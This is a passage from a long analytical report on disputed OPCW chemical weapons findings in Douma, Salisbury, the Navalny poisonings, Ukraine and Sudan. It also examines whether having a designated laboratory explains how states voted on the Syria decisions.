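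The team instead relied on which compounds had formed and where. Chlorine atoms attach one by one to phenols, compounds present in many materials. Bleach can make trichlorophenol, which has three chlorine atoms, but according to the team's chemist, only chlorine gas is reactive enough to add a fourth. A laboratory found the four-chlorine form, tetrachlorophenol, in concrete from the room below the rooftop cylinder. Another laboratory found it in a pillow cover and paint from the bedroom. Concrete from across the street contained only forms with one or two chlorine atoms, and a control sample 20 metres from the entrance had no reportable amount.

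The team also considered pesticides as a possible source of the tetrachlorophenol. Tetrachlorophenol contaminates the wood preservative pentachlorophenol, but the laboratories did not find that preservative. The concrete sample with tetrachlorophenol is less secure evidence because someone outside the OPCW collected it on 8 April, and the team had to reconstruct its chain of custody.

Inspectors collected the wood samples themselves. Laboratories found both trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride in conifer wood from the basement of one building and from the bed in the other. Chlorine forms bornyl chloride from a natural component of conifer resin. The chemist said that chlorine gas was the only single chemical that would produce both compounds. A person staging the attack would have had to apply acid and bleach separately, rinsing the wood in between.

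The mission had not assessed this combination in 2019, and the chemist acknowledged that the scientific literature had not described it at the time of the attack. That makes it very unlikely that anyone would have known to fake it, but it also means that one of the team's strongest chemical arguments depends on knowledge that emerged from the Douma investigation.

One laboratory then exposed pieces of the wood to concentrated chlorine. Trichlorophenol rose about fivefold in the pieces that had been most exposed before the test and a hundredfold in the least exposed, because those still had more unreacted material. The earlier exposure was greater near the floor than about two metres above it, as expected of a gas 2.5 times heavier than air.

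Together, these results are good evidence that someone released chlorine gas in both buildings. In May 2019 Russia said it did not contest that the cylinders may have contained chlorine. Its dispute with the OPCW was mainly over who had put them there.

### What killed the people in the building

The toxicologists whom the mission consulted in June 2018 raised a different objection. The 307's *Revealed*, an article on a blog hostile to the OPCW, quotes leaked minutes in which they saw "no correlation between symptoms and chlorine exposure". They said heavy frothing caused by fluid in the lungs would not appear in the three to four hours between the reported attack and the videos. *‘Highly Protected’*, an article by Mate, a journalist critical of the organisation, identifies them as German military toxicologists and reports that they also found it strange that the victims had apparently died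 at once, in piles, without escaping.

In its section on symptoms, the team answered the timing objection but did not mention the 2018 consultation. It asked another toxicologist, who had not worked on Douma before, to review anonymised accounts from 55 people. Chlorine at 25 to 50 parts per million causes fluid in the lungs after three or four hours, but above 400 it can kill within minutes. The team had information that the concentration in the building was at least 1,000 parts per million.

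In two computer models, gas from the roof blocked the way out of the third-floor apartments after about 20 seconds and the second-floor ones after a minute, which could explain why people did not escape. Some residents had probably left the basement for higher floors, which was the usual advice in a chemical attack. UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* quotes Director-General Fernando Arias telling the Security Council that the basement and upper floors "were lethal places to stay".

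If the concentration was that high, the objection about timing largely fails. But the models assumed that the rooftop cylinder released its chlorine rapidly, so they cannot prove that it did. A video taken about an hour after the attack shows frost on the cylinder, which is separate evidence of a rapid release because a tank of liquefied gas becomes very cold when it empties quickly.

Other symptoms are harder to interpret. The team acknowledged that none of them was exclusive to chlorine. It attributed contorted limbs to seizures caused by lack of oxygen, but did not explain how chlorine would produce the pinpoint pupils it saw in images of some victims. Nerve agents often cause pinpoint pupils, but the laboratories found no nerve agents. The mission had written in 2019 that it could not link the symptoms to a specific chemical without autopsy records or samples from the dead.

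The team also considered whether someone had brought in bodies from elsewhere. It saw no wounds, and fully developed rigor mortis suggested that the victims had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours before rescuers carried them out early on 8 April. The bodies were therefore unlikely to be days old, though some victims could have died before the evening attack. Survivors' accounts and the distribution of the bodies fit a chlorine attack better than this explanation.

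Witnesses may have been under pressure from either side. Lucas (2026), in *Now and Then*, interviewed Hassan Diab, who said he was forced at age 11 to lie about the attack. Justin K.P. argues that testimony given since Assad's fall could also be coerced or biased. Because the politics have changed, a retraction deserves attention, but it cannot replace the physical evidence. Chlorine is the best-supported explanation for the deaths, although the toxicologists' disagreement has not been publicly resolved.

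### How the OPCW handled dissent

The leaked draft, OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), has a blank where its document number should be, which suggests that the OPCW never issued it in that form. Critics attribute the original draft to Brendan Whelan, the mission member known as "Inspector B", and say managers removed doubts about chlorine from it. Colleagues are supposed to correct drafts, so a change between a draft and a published report is not by itself evidence of manipulation, but leaving out the toxicologists' advice is more serious.

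According to Mate, the OPCW complained in a legal case that Whelan's letters to Arias contained information from toxicology experts that was classified as "Highly Protected" and "not included in the Final Report". If the quotation is accurate, the OPCW has acknowledged leaving the information out, but not that the experts were right. The OPCW had a reason to protect the experts' identities, but the mission could have described their objections without naming them, as the team did with its own experts in 2023. Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Issues Fact-Finding Mission Report on Chemical Weapons Use Allegation in Douma* (2019) reprinted an announcement that listed toxicological analyses among the evidence, so readers would not have known that some toxicologists disagreed.

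After Henderson's assessment leaked, Arias said it touched on attribution, which was outside the mission's mandate. This is only a partial justification, because the mission used other ballistic analyses to examine how the cylinders had landed. The team quoted and answered Henderson's main arguments, but member states waited nearly four years for that reply.

The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission*, by critics of the investigation, also objected that the mission had considered no competing explanation, had merged all the testimony into one account, and had not explained why it interviewed new witnesses in October 2018. The team addressed the first objection in 2023 by examining several staging scenarios. It acknowledged minor differences between witnesses but still mostly combined their accounts.

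In February 2020 Arias published the results of an inquiry into the leaks. The outside investigators concluded that Henderson and Whelan had breached their duty of confidentiality, but they did not re-examine the chemistry or engineering. Arias said that Henderson had not been a member of the mission and that Whelan had left the OPCW before most of the analysis was done. Mate describes both as members of the Douma team.

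Whelan challenged his censure before the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears staff complaints against international bodies. According to Mate, the tribunal awarded him damages and told the OPCW to withdraw its decision. The ruling concerns how the OPCW treated Whelan and does not establish whether chlorine killed the people in Douma.

Some outside critics go much further than the inspectors. Robinson, in *The Wheels Come off the CW Narrative*, alleges that the whole account of Syrian chemical attacks is a strategic deception. According to Justin K.P., Henderson, by contrast, accepts that there was a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. The hidden munitions that inspectors found in 2026 count strongly against Robinson's broader claim, but they do not show how two chlorine cylinders reached Douma.

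### What a member state could have checked

The disagreements were mostly about interpretation, and partly about what the mission had left out. None of the main objections depends on a laboratory having misidentified a compound.

| Question | Source of the disagreement | What a state would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the compounds come from chlorine gas? | Interpretation | Conifer wood, concrete, chlorine, bleach and a suitable laboratory |
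| Did the cylinders fall from a helicopter? | Interpretation | Ballistics experts, the measurements and, ideally, the cylinders |
| Did chlorine kill the 43 people? | Interpretation | Toxicologists, medical records and samples from the dead |
| Did the mission leave out contrary advice? | Editing | Internal drafts and minutes |

A government with a laboratory could have done more to check the findings here than in the Ltamenah case, where it needed chemicals from Syria's stockpile. Its chemists could have exposed conifer wood to chlorine gas and to bleach and checked whether only the gas produced both markers. They could also have tested whether bleach makes tetrachlorophenol. Neither experiment requires a designated laboratory or a sample from Douma. The results could have confirmed or weakened the team's reasoning, but they could not have shown that the samples were authentic or that the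 OPCW's laboratories had analysed them correctly.

A dependent state without such a laboratory could have asked an engineer to examine the published dimensions and speeds. The engineer could have seen that Henderson's 500-metre minimum was an assumption, but could not have examined the cylinders after they were destroyed. Syria had said it was keeping them in a secure place for its own investigation, but it never shared the results with the team.

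Syria and Russia had the best opportunity to produce contrary evidence. On 9 April, 12 days before the inspectors, a Russian general visited the building where people had died, and Russia had designated laboratories. Syria, as the inspected state, had a right to duplicates of the inspectors' samples. The team asked both governments for information but received no evidence that supported the claim that the attack was staged. In February 2022 Russia repeated its objection to the team's mandate and said it had no duty to cooperate.

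No laboratory could have settled the dispute over editing. If Mate's account is right, Germany could have asked its own toxicologists what they had told the mission at the June 2018 meeting. Governments without experts there had to rely on leaked minutes they could not verify, or on a published report that did not mention the meeting.

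## Findings in the Salisbury, Navalny and Ukraine cases

Assad's government, which OPCW investigators blamed for most of the Syrian attacks they attributed, had no designated laboratory, but Russia has two. Russia's disputes with European governments over poisonings in England and Russia, and over tear gas in Ukraine, are therefore a better test of whether having a laboratory helps to settle disagreements. Both sides have good laboratories, so they should have been able to resolve these disputes if the main cause was a shortage of qualified chemists, but they have not.

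### Salisbury and the control sample

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. Chemists at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, and on 12 March Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that Russia was probably responsible. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, quotes some of her grounds. Of these, only the chemists' identification came from a laboratory. The others included Britain's knowledge that Russia had produced the agent and still could, and Russia's record of state-sponsored assassinations.

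Britain asked the OPCW for technical help, and OPCW staff collected their own samples in Salisbury. Four designated laboratories analysed samples and confirmed the identity of the chemical, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). The Secretariat completed its report on 12 April and, at Britain's request, sent it to all members. Ahmet Üzümcü, then Director-General, stressed that this work was not part of the British investigation.

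Two days later Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said that Moscow had received confidential information from one of the laboratories, in Spiez, Switzerland. According to RFE/RL, he cited a laboratory report dated 27 March. PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* reports his claim that the samples contained BZ, which incapacitates people by causing confusion and hallucinations, and a precursor of BZ. Lavrov said that the United States, Britain and other NATO countries had held BZ in their arsenals, but that Russia and the Soviet Union had never developed it.

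Üzümcü replied at a Council meeting on 18 April that the precursor, known as 3Q, came from a control sample that the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared. Unlike the control at Mariivka, which was soil from nearby ground, this one was a quality check. The OPCW put a known chemical in a sample and sent it out with the real ones to see whether the laboratories would find it. Two laboratories reported 3Q. Üzümcü added that the laboratories had identified no chemical in the Salisbury samples other than the poison.

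His explanation accounts for the precursor but not for BZ, which Lavrov said the laboratory had also found. The Spiez report would show which of them was right, but the Secretariat does not give members the laboratories' full reports because these could identify the laboratories. The OPCW had also refused a Russian request to name them. According to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018), Andreas Bucher, a Spiez laboratory spokesman, told Russian media that the laboratory's contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything.

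Members could partly check the claim that the 3Q came from a control sample. Üzümcü said that the report included the 3Q result. If he meant the report of 12 April, any government could see from its copy that the Secretariat had recorded the result before Lavrov spoke, which would rule out an excuse invented afterwards. It would not prove that the 3Q had been in a control sample, since only the OPCW's laboratory knew what it had put there. The head of that laboratory, Marc-Michael Blum, briefed the Council on how the system worked, so a delegation with a chemist could at least question him. Üzümcü told members that the system was "tried-and-true" and that they "must continue to put our faith in it".

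The OPCW's explanation is much more likely to be right than Lavrov's. Control samples are routine, and if the explanation were false, the OPCW's laboratory and two national ones would have had to stay silent about it. But a member state without access to the documents had to judge this by weighing motives and plausibility.

Russia's laboratories could do little to check the OPCW's Salisbury findings, because Britain was the inspected state and Russia had no right to a duplicate sample. Lavrov had to rely on a leak from a Swiss laboratory. Üzümcü proposed adding the Salisbury agent to the OPCW's analytical database, which would help other laboratories recognise it in future but would not let them check the OPCW's findings.

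### Navalny in 2020 and 2024

Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight from Siberia on 20 August 2020, and doctors moved him to a Berlin hospital two days later. In early September the German government announced that a military laboratory had found a Novichok nerve agent in samples taken from him. Laboratories in France and Sweden reached the same conclusion. Germany asked the OPCW for assistance, and OPCW staff collected separate blood and urine samples from him in Berlin.

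The OPCW announced in October 2020 that its designated laboratories had found traces of a similar nerve agent. It did not name the laboratories, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included the German, French or Swedish ones. If they did, the four results were less independent than they look. But the OPCW had collected its samples directly from Navalny, which made it hard to argue that Germany had tampered with them.

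Russia denied poisoning Navalny. Doctors in the Siberian city of Omsk, who had treated him first, said their tests had found no such poison. Both sides had capable chemists and had access to his blood at different times, but neither accepted the other's result.

Navalny died in a Russian prison colony on 16 February 2024. On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that epibatidine had very probably killed him, and Britain notified the OPCW the same day. The toxin occurs in the skin of an Ecuadorian frog and can also be synthesised. According to Press.lv, a Latvian news site, Navalny's relatives had taken biological samples out of Russia, and experts from the five countries independently reached the same conclusion.

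Even British statements are more certain that Russia poisoned Navalny in 2020 than that it did so in 2024. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, states without qualification that Russia used a Novichok against Navalny in 2020, but says it "highly likely" used epibatidine against him in 2024.

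All five governments have designated laboratories and could check one another's chemistry. Their agreement makes an analytical mistake unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about where the samples came from. If someone had contaminated the material before it left Russia, five good laboratories would all have found the same contaminant. OPCW staff had collected and sealed the samples in Berlin, but no OPCW inspector did so for these.

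Russia is better placed than anyone else to produce contrary evidence, because Navalny died in its custody and is buried in Moscow. Its investigators attributed his death to a "combined disease" in a decision his widow made public in August 2024. More than a hundred Russian doctors called for a criminal case. Russia's two designated laboratories could examine any tissue the authorities kept, but their analysis would persuade few of Russia's accusers because Russia is the suspect.

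The other members could check almost nothing without a portion of the samples, the laboratories' data and a reliable account of how the family obtained the material. On 16 February, Germany and 14 other states called for a thorough and transparent investigation. The OPCW could commission its own analysis if one of the five governments handed over samples and asked for help, but nobody could now recreate the missing first stage of custody.

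Russia argued that the OPCW should not discuss the case. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, told TASS that toxins fall under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. This argument is weak because the Chemical Weapons Convention also applies to toxins. It covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin and lists ricin and saxitoxin by name.

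The Insider also points out that in 2013, scientists at GosNIIOKhT, a Russian state institute that investigators have linked to the Novichok programme, published a way to make epibatidine. This shows that Russia had the means to make it, although the published method is available to chemists everywhere.

In November 2026 Britain welcomed the Executive Council's unanimous support for strengthening the OPCW's analysis of biological toxins, which could give members a better way to check such claims.

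### Ukraine's samples and the limits of the OPCW's task

Ukraine has the attack sites, witnesses and grenades, but no designated laboratory. The Secretariat has reported on three sets of Ukrainian samples, in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025. The June report covered Mariivka. The November report covered an attack near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024, and this is now the most important of the Ukrainian cases.

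OPCW (2024) reports that border guards heard a drone and then something hitting the ground. A soldier who went to look found a grenade in the trench, smelled a pungent odour and began to salivate heavily. His eyes watered for about five minutes. Two days later, Ukrainian investigators collected the grenade, soil from a dark splatter beside it and control soil from about ten metres away. Both designated laboratories found CS in the grenade and the splatter. Only one of them found CS in the control soil, at a very low concentration, which is the same kind of disagreement as at Mariivka.

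Several governments questioned the team's methods at that month's Conference. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied that Ukraine had asked the Secretariat only to identify the contents and nature of the grenade (OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2024)). Nobody had yet asked it to establish the full facts or help identify the perpetrators. The Secretariat concluded that a grenade containing CS "was found in a war zone, along confrontation lines".

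In July 2025 Ukraine (2025) asked him for an independent mechanism to identify perpetrators. By March 2026 several members had used Article IX of the Convention to ask Russia for clarification, a request that Ukraine (2026) supported. Any member can make such a request without a laboratory, but the reply is the accused government's own account. Tarabrin said in July that Russia had provided all its clarifications on time, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti.

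### The national report of November 2026

Ukraine did its own investigation of the Illinka attack, with technical help from the Secretariat, and sent its report to all members on 17 November 2026. It concluded that a Mavic 3 drone had dropped the grenade and that Russian forces were responsible. Quell (2026) wrote in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* that the report was the first to link the tear gas to the Russian military. The evidence included a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which the investigators said shows the grenade falling.

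Ukrainian investigators also found that a Russian state defence company mass-produces this type of grenade and that the grenades reach units at the front through a military arsenal, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. This supports the case but could not prove it alone, because soldiers in any war capture and reuse enemy munitions.

The Secretariat found that Ukrainian procedures for collecting samples, examining digital evidence and maintaining the chain of custody were consistent with its own standards. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) points out that this is not an OPCW finding that Russia was responsible. The table lists these claims separately.

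| Claim | Who made it | The Secretariat's part |
|---|---|---|
| The grenade contained CS | Two designated laboratories | Commissioned the analyses and reported the results |
| The grenade came from the trench | Ukrainian investigators | Checked seals, documents and metadata, and interviewed witnesses |
| A drone dropped it | Ukrainian investigators | Assessed their procedures |
| Russian forces were responsible | Ukrainian investigators | Assessed their procedures, but made no attribution |
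| A Russian colonel ordered a series of such attacks | Ukrainian prosecutors, in a separate case | None reported |

This arrangement falls between a government's own accusation and an attribution by the Secretariat, such as those on Syria. The attacked state gathers the evidence and names the culprit, while the OPCW provides the chemical analysis and checks the methods. Its practical advantages were that Ukraine did not need a designated laboratory and the members did not have to vote on a new investigation team.

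The disadvantage is that readers can easily mistake approval of the procedures for approval of the conclusion. Investigators can handle a video correctly and still misjudge who was flying the drone. Britain came close to making this mistake in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which said that the Secretariat had confirmed the methodology and that the conclusions were "clear". But Britain apparently recognised the difference, because it also called for "independent OPCW identification of those responsible".

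On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union made a similar request, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia*. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) gives the number as 35 countries.

Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 uses of munitions containing riot control agents and other toxic chemicals since 2022, about 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care. The OPCW Secretariat's three reports cover only five incidents. They make the wider claim more credible, but the total comes from Ukraine's records.

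### Russia's objections

Russia has challenged the OPCW's mandate, the samples and the attribution. After the Mariivka report, Russia's mission argued that technical assistance allows the Secretariat to assess chemicals but not to interview witnesses or collect videos, and called the samples "alleged trophies seized by the Ukrainians" (TASS's *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances*). In March 2025, Russia had already circulated a note doubting the chain of custody in the report on the three earlier incidents, according to Arms Control Today.

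These objections are in tension. Because Ukraine collected the samples, the Secretariat could check the chain of custody only by questioning witnesses and examining the recordings. If it had limited itself to chemistry, as Russia wanted, it would have had less basis for saying where a grenade came from. Russia's doubts about custody still have some merit, because no inspector saw the samples being collected.

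Russia's main objection to the national report concerns the video. According to Vivdych, Russia's envoy said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. If the channel has disappeared, other governments cannot inspect the original post and need a reliable archived copy. A copy from before Ukraine publicised the attack would be harder to dismiss as a later invention. A government could also check the video without chemists, by having an image analyst compare the trench in it with the investigators' footage.

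According to Lenta.ru, Azar Dzhioev, Russia's deputy envoy, said on 25 November that the accusers had falsified facts and offered no plausible explanation for any incident. He also said that the OPCW's professional standards were falling. He did not offer a different chemical result in the quoted remarks.

Russia has also accused Ukraine, telling the OPCW that it had found smoke grenades containing the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukrainian positions and that a Ukrainian drone had attacked a school building with the same chemical (TASS's *Russia waits for OPCW to react to Kiev's use of toxic chemicals*). Russia's mission complained in 2025 that the Secretariat had never asked it about such material.

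Russia has asked for an OPCW expert visit, and in September 2026 Tarabrin said that talks were continuing but involved many political considerations, according to RIA Novosti. A visit on the terms Ukraine received would be a fair test of both the Secretariat and Russia, because the Secretariat would have to examine Russia's samples as carefully as Ukraine's, and Russia would have to let OPCW staff question its witnesses in private. Russia's own laboratories can identify chloropicrin, but Russia needs the OPCW if it wants governments that distrust it to believe the result.

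### Sudan

The United States announced in May 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with a rival armed force. The government denied this and promised to investigate. At the OPCW's November 2026 Conference, Britain was still calling on Sudan to complete its national investigation and share the findings in full, and mentioned reports of "more systematic use".

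Ukraine's method is unlikely to work as well in Sudan, because the government investigating is also the accused. Ukraine wanted inspectors to see its evidence, but Sudan's government has a reason to delay or to report that it found nothing. The Secretariat could approve Sudan's laboratory procedures without knowing which sites the government had avoided.

Like Ukraine, Sudan has no designated laboratory, but the OPCW could send Sudanese samples to the same network of laboratories. Sudan lacks a government that both controls the sites and is willing to ask for the OPCW's help. Another member state could demand a challenge inspection under Article IX, but it would have to accept the political consequences of formally accusing Sudan. A foreign laboratory could analyse samples that refugees or aid workers carried across the border, but it would face the same doubts about custody as the laboratories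 that examined Navalny's samples.

### Technical capacity or political alignment

A good national laboratory helps a government make an accusation quickly. Britain named the type of agent eight days after the Salisbury attack, while the OPCW took more than five weeks to confirm it. Without its laboratory at Porton Down, Britain would have had to wait or ask an ally. Ukraine waited about two months for the OPCW's first results from Illinka.

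But countries did not split over these findings according to whether they had a designated laboratory. Only 24 member states have one, and Russia is among them, so at least 11 of the 34 countries that condemned Russia in November 2026, including New Zealand, had none. Russia has two, which both earned A's in the latest published test, and it rejected the findings in every case in which it was accused. Apart from the claim about BZ and the negative tests in Omsk, its objections were mostly about custody, mandates and motives, which a better laboratory would not resolve.

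Political alignment fits the pattern better. The five governments that made the epibatidine claim launched a joint initiative in March 2026 to hold Russia accountable, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. All five support Ukraine in the war. This does not mean they are wrong, since governments may have turned against Russia partly because they found the earlier evidence convincing.

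The cases are too similar to separate these explanations fully. Russia is the accused in all of them except Sudan, so they cannot show whether Western governments would more readily accept an unwelcome finding against an ally. Russia also did not receive a share of the OPCW's samples from Salisbury, Berlin or Ukraine. If its chemists had analysed the same material and published the same result, Russia would have found it harder to dispute the chemistry, though it could still have denied responsibility.

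## How states without designated laboratories have voted on chemical weapons findings

The OPCW's Conference held recorded votes on Syria in June 2018, April 2021 and November 2023. In each vote, states without a designated laboratory abstained several times as often as states with one. But most of this difference is regional. Outside Africa and Asia, states without laboratories hardly ever abstained in 2021 or 2023, so a lack of laboratories is unlikely to be the main reason for abstaining.

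### Four decisions on Syria

In June 2018, Britain proposed giving the Secretariat the power to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Members first rejected five amendments, from Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi, none of which won more than 23 votes. They then adopted the British draft, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). McLeish explains in *Chemical weapons* that, in the same decision, members told the Director-General to propose an independent expert arrangement that could help any state identify who had used chemical weapons on its territory.

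After the Investigation and Identification Team attributed the Ltamenah attacks to the Syrian air force in 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and answer other questions. Syria did not comply, and France then proposed suspending some of its rights. The Conference voted on 21 April 2021, after attempts to reach consensus had failed (AP, 2021). Syria lost its rights to vote, stand for election and hold office in the OPCW. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that the OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before.

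The November 2023 decision called for more from other governments, including collective measures to restrict transfers of chemicals to Syria and to support international investigations (OPCW, 2023).

| Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018: power to attribute | 82 | 24 | 26 | 61 |
| April 2021: suspension of Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | 57 |
| November 2023: measures on Syria | 69 | 10 | 45 | 69 |

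The later figures come from two OPCW reports, *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) and *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2023). Both name every state that abstained, but the 2018 report does not. McLeish counts 26 abstentions in 2018. *Sanctioning Syria*, an article on The Trench blog about the 2018 and 2021 votes, counts 27, including Bahrain, which voted in favour according to the official record.

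Abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds majority, so they make a decision easier to adopt. The 2023 measures won 87% of the votes cast for or against, although only 36% of the OPCW's members voted for them. Abstaining states could have blocked each of the three decisions by voting against it. This would have required at least 18 of the 26 abstainers in 2018, 29 of the 34 in 2021 and 25 of the 45 in 2023.

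The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), an article by the Syrian state news agency, reports that the decision was made by consensus, so no Council member formally objected. There is therefore no roll call for comparing states with and without designated laboratories, and the 152 states outside the Council had no vote.

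When the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in 2026, it cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). AP (2026) wrote that the decision rewarded Syria's cooperation and its willingness to destroy hidden weapons. The 2021 decision to suspend those rights had tied the end of the suspension to a full declaration of Syria's weapons and facilities. The stated reasons in 2026 were mainly about the new government's conduct, so the decision is weak evidence of whether Council members accepted the earlier attributions.

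### Votes with and without a laboratory

The OPCW's March 2021 list had designated laboratories in 20 states, and Brazil had joined them by September 2023. The table uses the lists from these two dates to separate the votes of states with and without designated laboratories, and counts suspended laboratories as designated. The 2018 figures are approximate because they use the March 2021 list, and a few laboratories may have gained or lost designation in between. The last column gives abstentions as a share of the states that voted or abstained.

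| Vote | States | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | Share abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 with a laboratory | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 2018 | 173 without | 67 | 20 | 25 | 61 | 22% |
| 2021 | 20 with a laboratory | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 2021 | 173 without | 72 | 11 | 33 | 57 | 28% |
| 2023 | 21 with a laboratory | 15 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10% |
| 2023 | 172 without | 54 | 6 | 43 | 69 | 42% |

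Every state with a designated laboratory took part in all three votes, and few abstained. The same 15 voted in favour each time, and China, Iran and Russia voted against. India voted against in 2018 and then abstained twice, while Pakistan abstained in 2018 and then voted against twice.

States with designated laboratories were more likely than other states to oppose the two later decisions. In 2021, four of the 20 voted against, compared with 11 of the 116 other states that took part. Having a laboratory therefore does not seem to make a government more likely to accept the OPCW's conclusions. But the 20 include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and several regional powers, which would probably take sides in disputes like this even without laboratories.

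In 2021, states without designated laboratories cast 72 of the 87 votes for the first suspension in the OPCW's history, even though they depended on other countries' chemists.

About a third of the states without laboratories did not vote in 2021. Most of these had not registered for the session, which the OPCW held during the pandemic. The Trench points out that some members have no permanent mission in The Hague and that a state must be physically present to vote. For a small foreign ministry that cannot send a delegate, this is a more basic obstacle than a shortage of chemists. Other states may have lost their vote because of unpaid dues. Nearly half of the African and Latin American members did not vote, compared with none of the Western group.

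### The difference between regions

The next table covers only states without designated laboratories and shows their votes by regional group. Each vote column gives the numbers for, against and abstaining.

| Regional group | April 2021 | Share abstaining | November 2023 | Share abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 11, 1, 16 | 57% | 4, 2, 21 | 78% |
| Asia | 14, 6, 15 | 43% | 6, 2, 19 | 70% |
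| Eastern Europe | 17, 2, 0 | 0% | 17, 1, 1 | 5% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 14, 2, 1 | 6% | 11, 1, 2 | 14% |
| Western Europe and other states | 16, 0, 1 | 6% | 16, 0, 0 | 0% |

Of the 53 states outside Africa and Asia that had no designated laboratory, only two, the Holy See and Mexico, abstained in 2021. Abstention should have been common in all five regional groups if governments abstained because they could not check the chemistry. Colombia and Iceland were no better able than Kenya or Nepal to test a sample from Syria, but they voted for the suspension while Kenya and Nepal abstained.

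Lacking a laboratory could still affect how states vote within Africa and Asia. We cannot use these votes to test this in Africa, because no African state had a laboratory at the time. In Asia, one of the six states with a laboratory abstained in 2021, compared with 15 of the 35 others that took part. That fits the idea that laboratories make governments more confident, but six states are too few to rely on, and three of them voted against the suspension.

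Brazil was the only country to gain its first designated laboratory between the 2021 and 2023 votes. It voted for the suspension in 2021 and abstained on the 2023 measures. The laboratory probably had nothing to do with this change, since eight states without one did the same: Bahrain, Botswana, Brunei, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Morocco, the Philippines and Uruguay. Japan, Poland and Türkiye voted for all three decisions before their laboratories were designated.

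### What governments said about their votes

Few governments explained their abstentions. In 2021, seven of the 33 abstainers without laboratories did so at the session: Algeria, the Holy See, Laos, Malaysia, Mexico, South Africa and Tunisia. In 2023, only three of 43 did: Bangladesh, Bolivia and Malaysia. The OPCW's session reports list these speakers but not their reasons, which each delegation may publish separately.

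SIPRI reports that at the OPCW's Review Conference in May 2023, many members of the Western, Eastern European and Latin American groups fully supported the Secretariat's work, including the Investigation and Identification Team. Most of these states have no designated laboratory. The conference adopted only a procedural report, without a vote. Delegations from every region regretted the lack of consensus but disagreed about who was to blame. Some complained that the OPCW had become politicised, and others that certain states were unwilling to address the use of chemical weapons.

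Syria, which had no designated laboratory, gave eight reasons for voting against the 2018 decision. According to McLeish, it called the decision "politicized" and "based on deceit", and alleged that the sponsors had used threats. Syria was the accused, so its objections are poor evidence of what other governments without designated laboratories thought.

A state could support the Convention and still oppose measures against Syria. The State of Palestine (2021) voted against the suspension but began its explanation by declaring its "principled commitment" to the OPCW's mission.

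India has a designated laboratory, but its explanation is the clearest account of why a government might abstain without rejecting the evidence. India (2021) condemned any use of chemical weapons and said that investigations should be "impartial and objective" and follow the Convention's procedures. It wanted to resolve the matter through consultation and dialogue. It did not say whether it believed Syria had carried out the attacks.

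India did not give a lack of information as a reason for its vote, though that is the reason one would most expect from a government that cannot check a finding. This is unsurprising, since India has chemists who can read an OPCW report. A government without such chemists might have been reluctant to admit publicly that it could not judge the evidence, but there are too few published explanations to show how common this was.

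The regional groups also made joint statements, but these cannot explain votes that split a group. Kenya spoke for the African Group at the session that suspended Syria. Eleven African states then voted for the suspension, one voted against and 16 abstained, including Kenya. Ghana spoke for the group in 2023 and also abstained. Peru, which represented the Latin American and Caribbean states in 2018, voted for the attribution power, but three members of its group voted against it and several abstained.

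The Non-Aligned Movement, an association of about 120 mostly developing countries, was just as divided. In 2021 Chile voted for the suspension, Iran voted against it and Indonesia abstained. Azerbaijan spoke for the movement in 2020 and Venezuela in 2023, but neither appears in the roll call that followed its statement. Venezuela may have lost its vote because of unpaid dues, but the official report gives no reason for its absence.

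### Alliances and regional solidarity

Alliances explain many of the votes for and against. All 27 countries now in the European Union voted for all three decisions, including the 19 that had no designated laboratory in March 2021. The Trench credits EU coordination for the steady support in Western and Eastern Europe.

The six members of the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia, all voted against suspending Syria. The day before, they had declared in their *Joint Statement by the Member States of the Collective Security Treaty Organization* (2021) that they were firmly committed to a world free of chemical weapons. In 2023, only Russia and Belarus voted against the measures, while Armenia and Kazakhstan abstained and the other two did not vote.

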